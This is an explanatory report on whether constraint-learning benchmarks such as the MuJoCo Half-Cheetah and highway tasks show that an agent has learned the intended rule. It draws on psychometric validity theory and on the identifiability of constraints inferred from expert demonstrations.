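# Do constraint-learning benchmarks show that an agent has learned the intended rule?

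## How constraints are learned and how benchmarks score them

Constraint learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a simulated robot, a controller for a medical device or a language model, learns to respect a limit on its behaviour while it pursues a task. The limit may be a region a robot must stay out of, a speed a car must not exceed, or a rule about what a chatbot may tell people. The field grew out of reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. Designers often find it easy to reward the task but hard to write down everything the agent should avoid while doing it. For example, a formula for good driving may reward arriving soon, but it rarely specifies that the driver should keep her distance from lorries and stay further back in the rain.

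Researchers usually grade the result on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which anyone can run a method and compare scores. The main score is the violation rate, the share of test runs in which the agent breaks the limit. A low rate does not necessarily show that the agent has learned the intended rule, the one its designers had in mind, because the agent may stay within the limit for unrelated reasons. For example, a robot that has never learned to walk will not walk into a forbidden zone, whether or not it has learned to avoid that zone.

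### The constrained decision problem

A reinforcement learning agent moves through states and picks an action in each. For a robot, a state is a list of positions, joint angles and speeds, and an action is a set of forces on the joints. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in every state. After each step the agent receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. A cost is a second number, separate from the reward, that measures unwanted behavior. In the simplest case, it equals 1 when the agent breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise.

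With both accounts in place, the agent has to earn as much reward as it can on average while its average cost stays below a limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le \epsilon$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $r$ and $c$ are the reward and cost. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and $\epsilon$ is the most cost the agent may accumulate.

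The size of $\epsilon$ can determine whether a constraint is hard or soft. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a limit of three units of energy. A hard constraint applies the limit to every run, while a soft constraint applies it to the average across runs, so the agent can exceed it in one run if it uses less energy in others. When costs are never negative, $\epsilon = 0$ gives a hard constraint on anything that carries a cost. A violation rate of 5% is a failure under a hard limit but can be full compliance under a soft one, so the rate means little unless the type of limit is specified.

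The usual algorithm for solving the problem maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. It raises $\lambda$ while the agent's cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit.

### Three ways to learn a constraint

An agent can learn a constraint from penalties if someone has already written the rule in code as a cost function. During training, the agent receives a cost each time it does something forbidden, and it gradually learns to avoid whatever triggered it. Safety Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated safety tasks, works this way. In the tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses from it, a robot incurs a cost when it touches a hazard, displaces one, leaves a safe region or exceeds a velocity limit.

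Often nobody can write down the constraint an agent should follow. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a highway, where the right gap between cars depends on speed, congestion and weather. Good drivers respect this limit without being able to state it. The designer can instead record an expert who respects the constraint and have the learner infer what the expert was avoiding. This is called inverse constraint learning, and most of the benchmarks relevant to this report are designed for it.

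To train a language model to follow a rule, developers fine-tune a model that already predicts words, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of text. They can use example conversations in which the replies follow the rule. Or they can write the rule as a principle, have a model criticise and rewrite replies according to it, and train on the rewritten replies. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the reply. Violations can't be calculated from coordinates, so a person or another model has to judge whether a reply breaks the rule.

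### The inverse constraint learning loop

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with an example in which two bridges lead to a goal and the lower one is quicker. A lion sits on the lower bridge in the real world, but not in the simulator where the agent trains. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper bridge. An agent that sees the expert give up reward for no visible reason can conclude that something is wrong with the lower bridge.

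The learner in this setting is given the reward and a set of expert trajectories, which are recorded runs of states and actions. Researchers fix the reward in advance because, as Gaurav and colleagues point out, it is otherwise hard to tell whether an observed behaviour obeys a constraint or maximises some other reward.

1. Take the current guess at the constraint, which at the start may forbid nothing, and train a policy that earns as much reward as possible within it.
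2. Run that policy and set its trajectories beside the expert's.
3. Where the agent collects reward by going somewhere the expert never goes, raise the cost of going there.
4. Train the policy again under the new constraint, and repeat until the agent's trajectories match the expert's.

In a grid-world example from the survey by Liu and colleagues, the agent first heads straight for the goal. The expert took a detour, so the learner forbids squares on the direct path. The agent then finds the next-shortest path, the learner forbids part of that too, and after a few rounds only a route like the expert's remains.

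Why does the learner forbid *well-rewarded* behaviour in particular? The answer lies in the statistical model that Anwar and colleagues take over from earlier work. It treats the expert as somebody who picks a trajectory $\tau$ with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward, among those that the constraint set $C$ allows:

$$p(\tau\mid C)=\frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\tau))}{Z_C}\ \text{ if } C \text{ allows } \tau,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

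$\beta$ describes how close to optimal the expert is, and $Z_C$ is the sum of $\exp(\beta\, r)$ over all allowed trajectories, which makes the probabilities sum to one. The learner searches for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable.

Suppose three routes are worth 2, 1 and −3, the expert takes the one worth 1, and $\beta = 1$. With no constraint, the model gives the expert's choice a probability of 0.27. Forbidding the route worth 2 raises that probability to 0.98, while forbidding the route worth −3 leaves it at 0.27. The demonstration is therefore strong evidence that the route worth 2 is forbidden, but almost no evidence about the route worth −3, which the expert would have skipped anyway.

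In a continuous world, a method can't try forbidding each state in turn, so Anwar and colleagues train a neural network that gives every state and action a score between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). An extra term in the training objective pushes the scores towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than is needed to explain the expert's behaviour.

Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version of a loop of this kind converges to a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert, provided no other policy earns as much reward as the expert's. Their practical algorithm replaces one of the optimisations with an easier one and loses this guarantee, although it still converged in their experiments. The theorem does not guarantee that the learned constraint is the expert's own, since several constraints can fit the same demonstrations.

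### The first common benchmark

Early papers on the loop built their own test worlds, many of them small grids, and made their own demonstrations, so their results were hard to compare. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the field's first common benchmark.

The benchmark's core is five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, each constrained by one threshold on one coordinate. The Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, earns reward for the distance it covers at each step of a 1,000-step run. Running backwards is easier for it than running forwards, so the constraint limits how far back it may go (x ≥ −3). The four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker have the same limit. The Swimmer moves forwards more easily, so its limit is in front (x ≤ 0.5). The fifth robot is a cart that balances a pole. It earns up to ten times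 as much reward per step on the left as on the right, so the constraint limits how far left it may go (x ≥ −0.015).

Two further tasks take place on a highway and use drone recordings of traffic in Germany, which Liu and colleagues cut into 3,041 scenarios. The agent drives one car among the recorded ones. One task requires it to stay below 40 metres per second, and the other requires it to stay at least 20 metres from other cars.

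Liu and colleagues chose these limits themselves so that they could check a learned constraint against the true one. They could not do this with real drivers, because nobody knows exactly which constraints real drivers obey. Because the constraints are artificial, the demonstrations cannot come from people. They come from agents trained by the pricing method described above, using the true cost function, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues ran these agents, discarded every run that contained a violation, and kept the rest until they had enough. They note that nothing guarantees that the remaining runs are the best possible, although the loop roughly assumes they are.

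They also tuned the thresholds so that an agent unaware of the limit would break it for extra reward, while an agent that knew the limit could obey it and still do the task. On the highway, these requirements ruled out the more natural choices. With a limit of 30 or 35 metres per second, many cars are already speeding when the scenario starts. The usual advice of a two-second gap would mean 60 metres at the average speed in the recordings, and agents that knew about a 60-metre rule kept to it by frequently driving off the road. The 20-metre rule amounts to a gap of two thirds of a second at that speed. It is workable as a test but odd as a rule for safe driving, and a perfect score would mean only that an agent had followed that rule.

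The benchmark measures the violation rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent breaks the constraint at least once, and the feasible reward, which is the reward the agent collects before it first breaks the constraint. A run with one bad step in a thousand therefore adds as much to the violation rate as a run with nine hundred. Both metrics describe the policy, so Liu and colleagues judge the learned constraint only indirectly, through the behaviour of an agent trained under it. They acknowledge that the method used to penalise violations during training is sensitive to its settings, so a policy can go wrong even when the learned constraint matches the true one. A bad score may therefore result from the policy training, and a good score may owe little to the learned constraint.

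Liu and colleagues don't describe any test scenarios kept separate from the training ones. Each robot has one track with one line on it, and on the highway, every restart draws one of the scenarios at random. They did mix violating runs into the demonstrations, up to 80% of them, and add random noise to the physics. Violation rates rose with the share of violating runs. Noise did little harm up to a point, and a moderate amount even lowered the violation rates of some methods, because it made the learned constraints stricter. But both changes alter what the learner trains on, so neither tests a finished policy in a new setting. Anwar and colleagues had already tested transfer by moving a constraint learned on the Ant to robots with other bodies.

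### Reading the results

Liu and colleagues compared four methods. MECL is Anwar and colleagues' loop. BC2L trains a plain classifier to tell the expert's runs from the agent's and treats behaviour that looks unlike the expert's as forbidden. GACL subtracts a penalty for such behaviour directly from the reward instead of tracking it separately. VICRL, their own method, learns a distribution over possible constraints instead of a single best guess. Each cell below gives the violation rate, then the average feasible reward.

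| Task and planted limit | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, x ≥ −3 | 0% / 3,480 | 47% / 870 | 40% / 3,020 | 0% / 3,810 |
| Ant, x ≥ −3 | 0% / 7,210 | 0% / 12,000 | 0% / 8,550 | 2% / 13,700 |
| Pendulum, x ≥ −0.015 | 100% / 0.85 | 58% / 5.73 | 73% / 1.02 | 39% / 6.64 |
| Walker, x ≥ −3 | 0% / 28 | 0% / 49 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
| Swimmer, x ≤ 0.5 | 42% / 578 | 84% / 141 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |
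| Highway, speed ≤ 40 m/s | 14% / −19.3 | 33% / −0.3 | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 |
| Highway, distance ≥ 20 m | 19% / −17.0 | 33% / 3.8 | 41% / 2.2 | 31% / 4.6 |

In the Walker environment, GACL never breaks the limit and earns a reward of 28, while MECL breaks it in 19% of runs and earns 127. GACL does better on violations alone, but the Walker earns reward by covering ground, so GACL's robot has probably not got far and may never have been in a position to break the limit. The gap in reward is too large to be an accident of a few runs, since the standard deviation is about 1 for GACL and about 52 for MECL. The smaller gap between MECL and VICRL could be an accident, since VICRL's reward of 93 has a standard deviation of 94.

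The pattern repeats in the two highway tasks, where GACL has the fewest violations and by far the lowest reward. Liu and colleagues found that this happens because its car leaves the road much more often than the others do, after which it is no longer speeding. The other three methods earn about the same reward, given standard deviations of 10 to 12, and break the limits in roughly 25% to 40% of runs.

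A method can have a low violation rate and still do well at the task. On the Swimmer, GACL has the fewest violations and also the highest reward. No method leads on every task, but VICRL gets the highest reward on four of the seven, including the Half-Cheetah, where it has no violations.

The Pendulum is the most demanding of the robot tasks. The cart earns its full reward only at x ≤ −0.01, and the limit is at −0.015, so it can earn full reward without breaking the limit only in a strip 0.005 units wide. An agent is unlikely to do well there without a good estimate of the limit. A run lasts up to 100 steps, each worth up to 1 point, and no method did well; the best averaged 6.64 points and broke the limit in 39% of runs.

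Liu and colleagues concede that simple linear limits are a narrow range of constraints. They argue that the learner still has to discover which of its many input features matters (the Ant alone has 113) and then find the threshold. This argument is reasonable but limited, because the two metrics do not measure whether the learner has done either.

In one side experiment, Liu and colleagues did compare the learned constraints with the true ones. They planted four different patterns of forbidden squares in a seven-by-seven grid, where the two are easy to plot side by side. Most of the methods produced a policy that matched the expert's well, but the constraints they learned differed significantly from the planted ones and in most settings forbade too much. This is the most direct evidence in the benchmark that an agent can behave well without having learned the right rule, though it comes only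 from small grids.

### What newer papers use

The Half-Cheetah's line at −3, which goes back to Anwar and colleagues, was still in use in October 2026. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) tests its method on five MuJoCo tasks from a 2024 paper. One task uses that line, and the others limit forward speed, a joint angle or the speed at which joints turn. The paper counts the violating steps in a 1,000-step episode, which is a finer measure than counting violating runs. On the Half-Cheetah, its method averages 54 violating steps and the main earlier method averages 83, with standard deviations of around 50 for both.

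They also score the learned constraint itself. In four mazes, they compare the region each method marks as unsafe with the region that is actually unsafe. They divide the area the two regions share by the area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. Their method averages 0.71 and the earlier one 0.43. In another test, they specify that the Half-Cheetah's constraint is a lower bound on x, so the learner only has to estimate its value. One method estimates −2.98, close to the true −3, and another estimates −1.23.

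Other researchers have moved to Safety Gymnasium, where the layout changes from run to run. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded 40 demonstrations per task from people at a keyboard, who incurred no cost. On a task in which a robot must reach a goal among obstacles, VICRL had a cost of 63, as did the loop of Anwar and colleagues in one of two configurations. The reinforcement learning algorithm underneath both had a cost between 57 and 61 when trained without constraints, so the demonstrations made no visible difference to safety in these results. In its other configuration, the older loop had an average cost of 43, with very large variation and a reward below zero. On a task with simple boundaries, VICRL did far better, with a cost of 5 against roughly 400 for an unconstrained agent.

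Some recent work no longer tries to recover a constraint. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the inference is ill-posed because more than one cost function can fit the demonstrations. Its learner instead receives two sets of demonstrations, one safe and one fast, and imitates the fast expert while staying within the situations and actions that the safe expert's demonstrations cover. This leaves no learned constraint to compare with the true one, so tests of the method have to rely on the agent's behavior. Seo and colleagues tested it on a revised version of DSRL, a collection of recorded data for safe reinforcement learning, and on a real mobile robot that learned from people steering it by remote control.

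## Stating what a good score is supposed to show

On the Half-Cheetah, VICRL had no violations and earned the highest reward of the four methods that Liu and colleagues compared. A reader may take this to mean that the robot stayed above x = −3 in the test runs, or that it has learned where the limit is and would stay within it on a different track. The second interpretation needs much more evidence than the first.

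Psychologists know this problem well, because they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly and have to infer them from answers and behaviour. They use the term validity for how well such an inference is supported. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, cites the US professional standards for testing, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular reading of test scores for a proposed use. Under this definition, researchers can judge whether the violation rate is valid only after specifying what they take it to show and how they plan to use it.

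### Four accounts of validity

The classic account of what a test score shows is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They begin with a simple case, in which an employer selects workers with a block-handling test and needs only a correlation between the scores and later job performance. Interpreting a score is harder when it is taken to measure an attribute that no single observation defines, which Cronbach and Meehl call a construct.

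Having learned the intended rule is a construct in this sense. Hardly anyone who says an agent has learned the rule means only that its violation rate is below 5%, though a designer could define it that way. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about hunger. Hours since the last meal are easy to count, but a psychologist who thinks of hunger as the body's need for food won't define it that way, because one animal may have used more energy than another in the same time.

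Cronbach and Meehl illustrate the evidence for a construct with an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, the correlation has another possible explanation, which is that the test measures academic ambition and ambitious students sweat more over exams. They then suppose that the scores correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The high correlation supports the anxiety interpretation, and the negligible ones make ambition an unlikely explanation.

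Cronbach and Meehl call the web of expected relations around a construct its nomological network, and they want testers to spell it out clearly enough for others to reject it. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it does not. For the Half-Cheetah, the network might include two predictions that a violation rate does not test: a robot that has learned the limit at −3 will still run backwards when it has room and a reason to, and it will stop short of −3 wherever it starts.

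Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result. Benchmark designers have one advantage over psychologists, who don't know a student's true level of anxiety. Liu and colleagues set the limit themselves, so they know exactly where it is.

Cronbach and Meehl distinguished several types of validity. Messick's *Validity* (1989) replaced them with one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they base on it. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) restates this view and applies it to any summary of consistent behaviour, not just exam marks. For Messick, validity comes in degrees, can change as evidence arrives, and includes the social consequences of using the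 test. He requires no single kind of evidence, but the evidence as a whole must make a compelling argument.

Messick describes two main ways a test can go wrong, and constraint benchmarks are open to both. A test may be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct, as a single line on a single track surely does. It may also measure things that have nothing to do with the construct. In one version of this, which he calls construct-irrelevant easiness, people do well for the wrong reason, like a pupil who already knows the passage in a reading test. The Walker that GACL trained, which never broke its limit and earned almost no reward, probably benefited from something similar. Language-model agents can benefit too. Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an earlier finding that agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks.

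Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers more of a procedure. The tester writes out the argument that leads from the observed performance to the conclusion, including its assumptions, and then checks whether each step is plausible. An argument from a violation rate to a decision might run like this:

1. The simulator flagged every crossing of the line, so the count is right.
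2. More runs under the same conditions would give about the same rate.
3. The rate would stay about the same outside the simulator.
4. A rate this low is good enough to let the robot work near people.

Someone who only wants to report the test can stop after the first step. Kane holds that more ambitious claims are more useful but need more support. He also separates interpreting a score from using it. Even if there is evidence that the robot has learned the limit, deploying it in a warehouse needs further justification, and a decision not to deploy it wouldn't show that it hasn't learned the limit.

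Caban gives a rough calculation of how validity losses compound in chains of this kind. If an evaluation loses 30% of its validity when the tasks are written, 20% in simulation and 25% in judging, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42% is left. The percentages are illustrative, and Caban presents the formula as a conceptual bound, not a theorem. It is still a useful warning against checking one step thoroughly and assuming the others are fine.

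Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a much simpler definition, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. In another paper, *Validity and Truth*, they treat validity as a matter of fact, so that a test is valid if and only if its scores measure the attribute. On this view, validity is a property of the test, and evidence only helps people find out whether the test has it.

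The disagreement with Messick and Kane is partly about terminology, but it makes a practical difference. Suppose a solid wall stops a robot from ever reaching the forbidden area of a building. Kane could accept a clean record as good support for the claim that the robot will keep out of that area in that building. Borsboom and his co-authors would point out that the record measures nothing about the robot's learning, because a robot that had learned nothing would have the same one. Both conclusions are correct, since the first is about what the robot will do in that building and the second is about what it has learned.

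Their definition concerns differences between agents, so a test can fail it even when the agent being tested has learned the rule perfectly. If a robot that knows the limit and a robot that cannot walk both score zero, the score does not measure knowledge of the limit.

### Four claims about an agent

Kane's approach requires the claim to be on paper before anyone can say how much evidence it needs. In constraint learning, people tend to draw one of four conclusions from a good score, and each is stronger than the one before:

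1. The agent complied in these tests (observed compliance).
2. It would comply in a stated range of new conditions (wider compliance).
3. What it learned agrees with the intended rule across that range (agreement).
4. The rule is what causes it to comply (cause).

Observed compliance describes only the runs that were tested. Estimating compliance even in further runs of the same kind requires statistical inference. An agent that breaks the limit in 5.8% of runs has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 50 independent runs without a violation (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 50 clean runs are compatible with a true violation rate of almost 6%.

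A claim of wider compliance must state the range of conditions it covers, such as starting positions between −2 and 10 on floors up to 20% more slippery than in training. An unlimited claim can't hold, because no robot can keep to x ≥ −3 if somebody carries it over the line. Stating the range makes the claim testable, and compliance within that range is often all that a user needs. But it doesn't require the agent to have learned any rule, since a robot that stands still complies from every one of those starting positions.

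Agreement is harder to establish because it also covers the places where the agent never goes. Let $D$ be the stated range of conditions, $c^*$ the true cost function and $\hat c$ the cost function that the agent learned. Let $V_D$ be the set of states and actions that the agent visits in those conditions, and $R_D$ the larger set that it could reach. Then:

$$\text{wider compliance:}\quad c^*(s,a)=0 \ \text{ for all } (s,a)\in V_D$$

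$$\text{agreement:}\quad \hat c(s,a)=c^*(s,a)\ \text{ for all } (s,a)\in R_D$$

A violation rate is measured only on $V_D$, which is small when the agent is cautious. Suppose the learner puts the Half-Cheetah's limit at 0 instead of −3. The trained robot then never breaks the true limit, but the learned limit is wrong everywhere between −3 and 0. Agreement doesn't guarantee compliance either, since a robot can accidentally cross a limit that the learner has located exactly. The stronger claim therefore has to include the weaker one as a separate condition.

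Methods do sometimes infer a limit in the wrong place. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) measures the squared distance between the true and inferred positions of a limit on versions of the Half-Cheetah and the Ant. The paper's own method consistently came close to the true position, while an earlier method, which learned from 200 demonstrations, tended to place the limit near the states where the demonstrations began. The Ant had to stay below 10 on one coordinate, so a robot that obeyed a limit placed too near its start would have complied without learning how far it could go. The distance is direct evidence of how well the inferred rule agrees with the intended one, but the test is restricted because both methods were given the form of the constraint, a single threshold, and only had to find its value.

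The claim about cause takes more care, because a trained policy of the usual kind does not use the learned cost function while it runs. The cost function affects the policy only during training, by penalising some behaviour. Saying that the rule causes the compliance therefore means that a different learned rule would have produced a different policy. A researcher can check this by training again without the learned constraint, or with the line in another place. Papadopoulos and Vouros came close to such a check on their obstacle task, where most of the learned constraints made no visible difference to safety. On the Half-Cheetah, a robot may run forwards because the learned constraint penalised running backwards, but it might have run the same way with the line at −1 or −6. In that case the constraint caused the compliance, but its exact position did not matter.

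Language models are harder still, because developers usually have no separate cost function to extract and inspect. Some researchers therefore avoid claims about inner causes. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses and make no claim about an underlying psychological state. This choice is defensible, and researchers who make it can still study wider compliance, as well as agreement to the extent that it shows in what the model permits and refuses. But they give up the claim that something in the test-taker produces the score, which Borsboom and his co-authors regard as the whole point of measurement.

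### Four rules for one robot

All this talk of "the rule" assumes that everyone knows which rule it is. On the Half-Cheetah, this is less obvious than it looks. Suppose a robot gets through every test run without a violation. At least four rules would produce that result:

1. Stay above x = −3.
2. Never run backwards.
3. Go only where the experts went.
4. Keep away from an obstacle that stands at −3.

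The simulator's cost function checks the robot's coordinate, so a robot that stays above −3 scores zero by definition. A robot that never runs backwards also stays above −3, because it starts in front of that line and only moves further from it. The experts' recorded runs contain no violations, so a robot that stays where the experts went can't cross the line either. A robot that avoids an obstacle at −3 will also stay on the right side of the line as long as the obstacle is there.

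Feasible reward alone does not show whether an agent has learned the intended rule. The Half-Cheetah earns its reward by covering distance, so a robot that stands still scores poorly, but one that only ever runs forwards can score well without having learned the rule.

The rules allow different behavior in other situations. A robot at x = 10 that could get more reward by going back to x = 5 may do so under the coordinate limit, but not if its rule is never to run backwards. A robot that may only go where experts went must stop at the furthest point any expert reached, while the coordinate limit lets it continue. Removing the obstacle lets a robot cross −3 if its rule was to avoid the obstacle, but not if its rule was the coordinate limit.

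Liu and colleagues formally define the constraint as the coordinate limit. However, they also explain that constraints of this type represent the locations of obstacles, and that an agent may reasonably infer that places no expert visited are unsafe. Three of the four rules therefore have some support in the same paper. The ambiguity is forgivable in a first benchmark, which its designers describe as a stepping stone to more complicated tasks. But until someone chooses one rule, nobody can say whether a robot that crosses −3 after the obstacle has gone is making a mistake.

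The choice also determines what a test can show. Suppose a tester varies only the starting position, and always starts the robot on ground that the experts covered. A robot following any of the four rules will comply every time, so the test could establish wider compliance over that range without showing which rule the robot has learned. To separate the rules, the tester has to change something that makes them require different behavior.

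For the obstacle rule, even that may be impossible. If the robot has no sensor that can detect an obstacle, it can't distinguish "the obstacle at −3" from "the coordinate −3", and it couldn't respond if the obstacle moved. A designer who cares about obstacles has to give the robot a way to observe them before asking whether it has learned to avoid them.

### How often benchmark designers define what they measure

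Two large reviews suggest that vague targets are common elsewhere in AI. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. In each one, they looked for a phenomenon to be measured, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task. In a well-known mathematics benchmark, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly.

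Of the 445 papers, 78.2% define the phenomenon. Reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the benchmarks have a definition that most people would accept. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) give any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted even an argument that the design better captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because reviewers who independently coded the same papers agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

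Safety benchmarks do not look better. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 38% explicitly ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, an outside regulation or a social standard. A definition can be precise without such grounding, as Liu and colleagues' limit at −3 is. But for a rule such as "do not help people harm themselves", a designer who uses no outside standard relies on their own judgement of what counts as help or harm.

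Yu and colleagues also found that 68% of the benchmarks use isolated, single-turn interactions, in which the model receives one message and gives one reply. For a chatbot that people talk to for an hour, a good score on such a test is evidence of little beyond observed compliance. A user may reach a forbidden answer through ten harmless-looking questions, and a single-turn test contains no such conversation. They also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on the share of runs that pass or fail, as the violation rate does. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat their exact counts as indicative, but the imbalance would remain even if a fair number of benchmarks were miscoded.

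Liu and colleagues' benchmark compares well with these in specifying the limit exactly. It is weaker at showing that an agent has learned that limit. They write that a benchmark must be able to determine whether the learned constraint is correct, which means checking whether it agrees with the specified limit. Their two metrics record only whether the agent's observed behavior complies with the limit.

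### Benchmarks that only rank methods

A designer could reply that this asks too much, because a benchmark may be meant only to rank methods under the same conditions. A ranking can be sound even when the absolute scores mean little, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy still ranks people correctly by weight.

This reply is partly right. To report that one method broke the limit less often than another on these seven tasks, a researcher needs only observed compliance, with enough runs to rule out luck. But the ranking becomes unreliable if an error favours some methods instead of affecting all of them equally. GACL probably benefits from such an error on the Walker and highway tasks, where its low violation rates come with very low rewards.

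People also tend to use rankings for more than reporting. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes four uses of AI evaluations: developers look for errors, buyers choose a system, operators and regulators judge whether it is ready, and researchers study what it can do. A developer who compares two versions of the same program overnight can often manage with observed compliance. A buyer needs wider compliance in a comparative form, meaning that the method with fewer violations on the benchmark must also have fewer in the buyer's own conditions, but the buyer doesn't need to know why. An operator or regulator needs to know the level of violations as well as the ranking, because the best of four methods may still be too dangerous to use.

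Researchers in inverse constraint learning need more from a score than the buyer does. Their methods are supposed to infer constraints, so a ranking of how well they do this should compare how closely the inferred constraints agree with the true ones. Ranking by violation rate can give a different order, because a method that forbids far too much may break the true limit less often than one that places the limit almost correctly.

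## Checking whether the training evidence can single out the rule

We can expect a learned constraint to match the true one only if the training evidence rules out the alternatives. A constraint is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence. Safe demonstrations usually fit many constraints. Identifiability depends on the demonstrations, the reward and the physics of the task, so a benchmark designer can check it before running any learning algorithm.

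### Why safe demonstrations fit many constraints

An expert who respects a limit never crosses it, so the demonstrations contain no violations to learn from. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) points out that if two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, the demonstrations give no reason to prefer one over the other.

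*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) counts the possible constraints in a small example. An agent on a five-by-five grid must take the shortest route from a start to a goal while avoiding a U-shaped block of cells. Each of the 25 cells is either safe or forbidden, so there are 2²⁵ possible constraints, or about 34 million, before any evidence. A demonstration shows that every cell on its route is safe. It also gives indirect evidence about forbidden cells, because any shorter route to the same goal must cross at least one, or the expert would have taken it.

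| Constraints that still fit after | 1 demonstration | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the safe routes only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Using the shorter routes as well | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

More demonstrations would not narrow the three possible rules to one. Two cells remain in doubt, and every shorter route through one of them also goes through the other. The evidence therefore shows that at least one of the two is forbidden, but not which one or whether both are.

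Chou and colleagues also prove a general limit. If an agent moves at most a distance Δx in one step, safe demonstrations can establish with certainty only that states within Δx of the edge of a forbidden region are forbidden. Any route that goes deeper must first pass through this outer layer, which is enough to explain why the expert avoided the route. On the Half-Cheetah, for example, no demonstration could show that x = −10 is forbidden, because the robot would have to cross the line at −3 to get there. The limit makes no difference while the robot stays in front of the line, but it matters if somebody pushes the robot over and wants to know whether it will treat the ground there as forbidden.

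How much a demonstration reveals also depends on the reward. If the expert is rewarded for taking the shortest path, a straight path to the goal gives no evidence about whether the cells on either side are forbidden, because the expert would have no reason to enter them anyway. Similarly, a driver who does 20 metres per second because of heavy traffic gives no evidence about whether 40 is allowed.

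### Why flexible learners forbid too much

In the statistical model that Anwar and colleagues use, $Z_C$ is a sum over allowed routes. Forbidding a route the expert did not take removes a term from this sum, which makes the demonstrations more probable. A learner that maximises this probability, with no restriction on what it may forbid, will therefore forbid every route the expert did not take.

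Kim and colleagues describe how the same thing happens in the training loop. Policy training commonly includes an entropy bonus, an extra reward for choosing actions somewhat randomly. The agent then has some chance of visiting every state it can reach, including safe ones that the expert had no reason to visit. The learner compares the agent's runs with the expert's and forbids those safe states because only the agent visits them. The resulting constraint can still produce a violation rate of zero on the task it was learned from.

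Recent methods have the same problem. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) tests a method on a grid where water is forbidden. The method learned from 20 routes by two kinds of expert, one that prefers grass and one that prefers rocks. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several ordinary tiles that neither kind of expert had visited. Across 50 sets of demonstrations, it found 96% of the forbidden tiles on average, and about 13% of the tiles it marked were allowed. False alarms became rarer with more demonstrations and slightly more common when the grid grew but the number of demonstrations stayed at 20.

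### Preferring the smallest constraint

Most methods deal with this by looking for the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) does this by repeatedly adding whichever constraint most increases the probability of the demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros note that finding the best set exactly would mean searching an intractable number of combinations, so methods approximate it by adding one constraint at a time.

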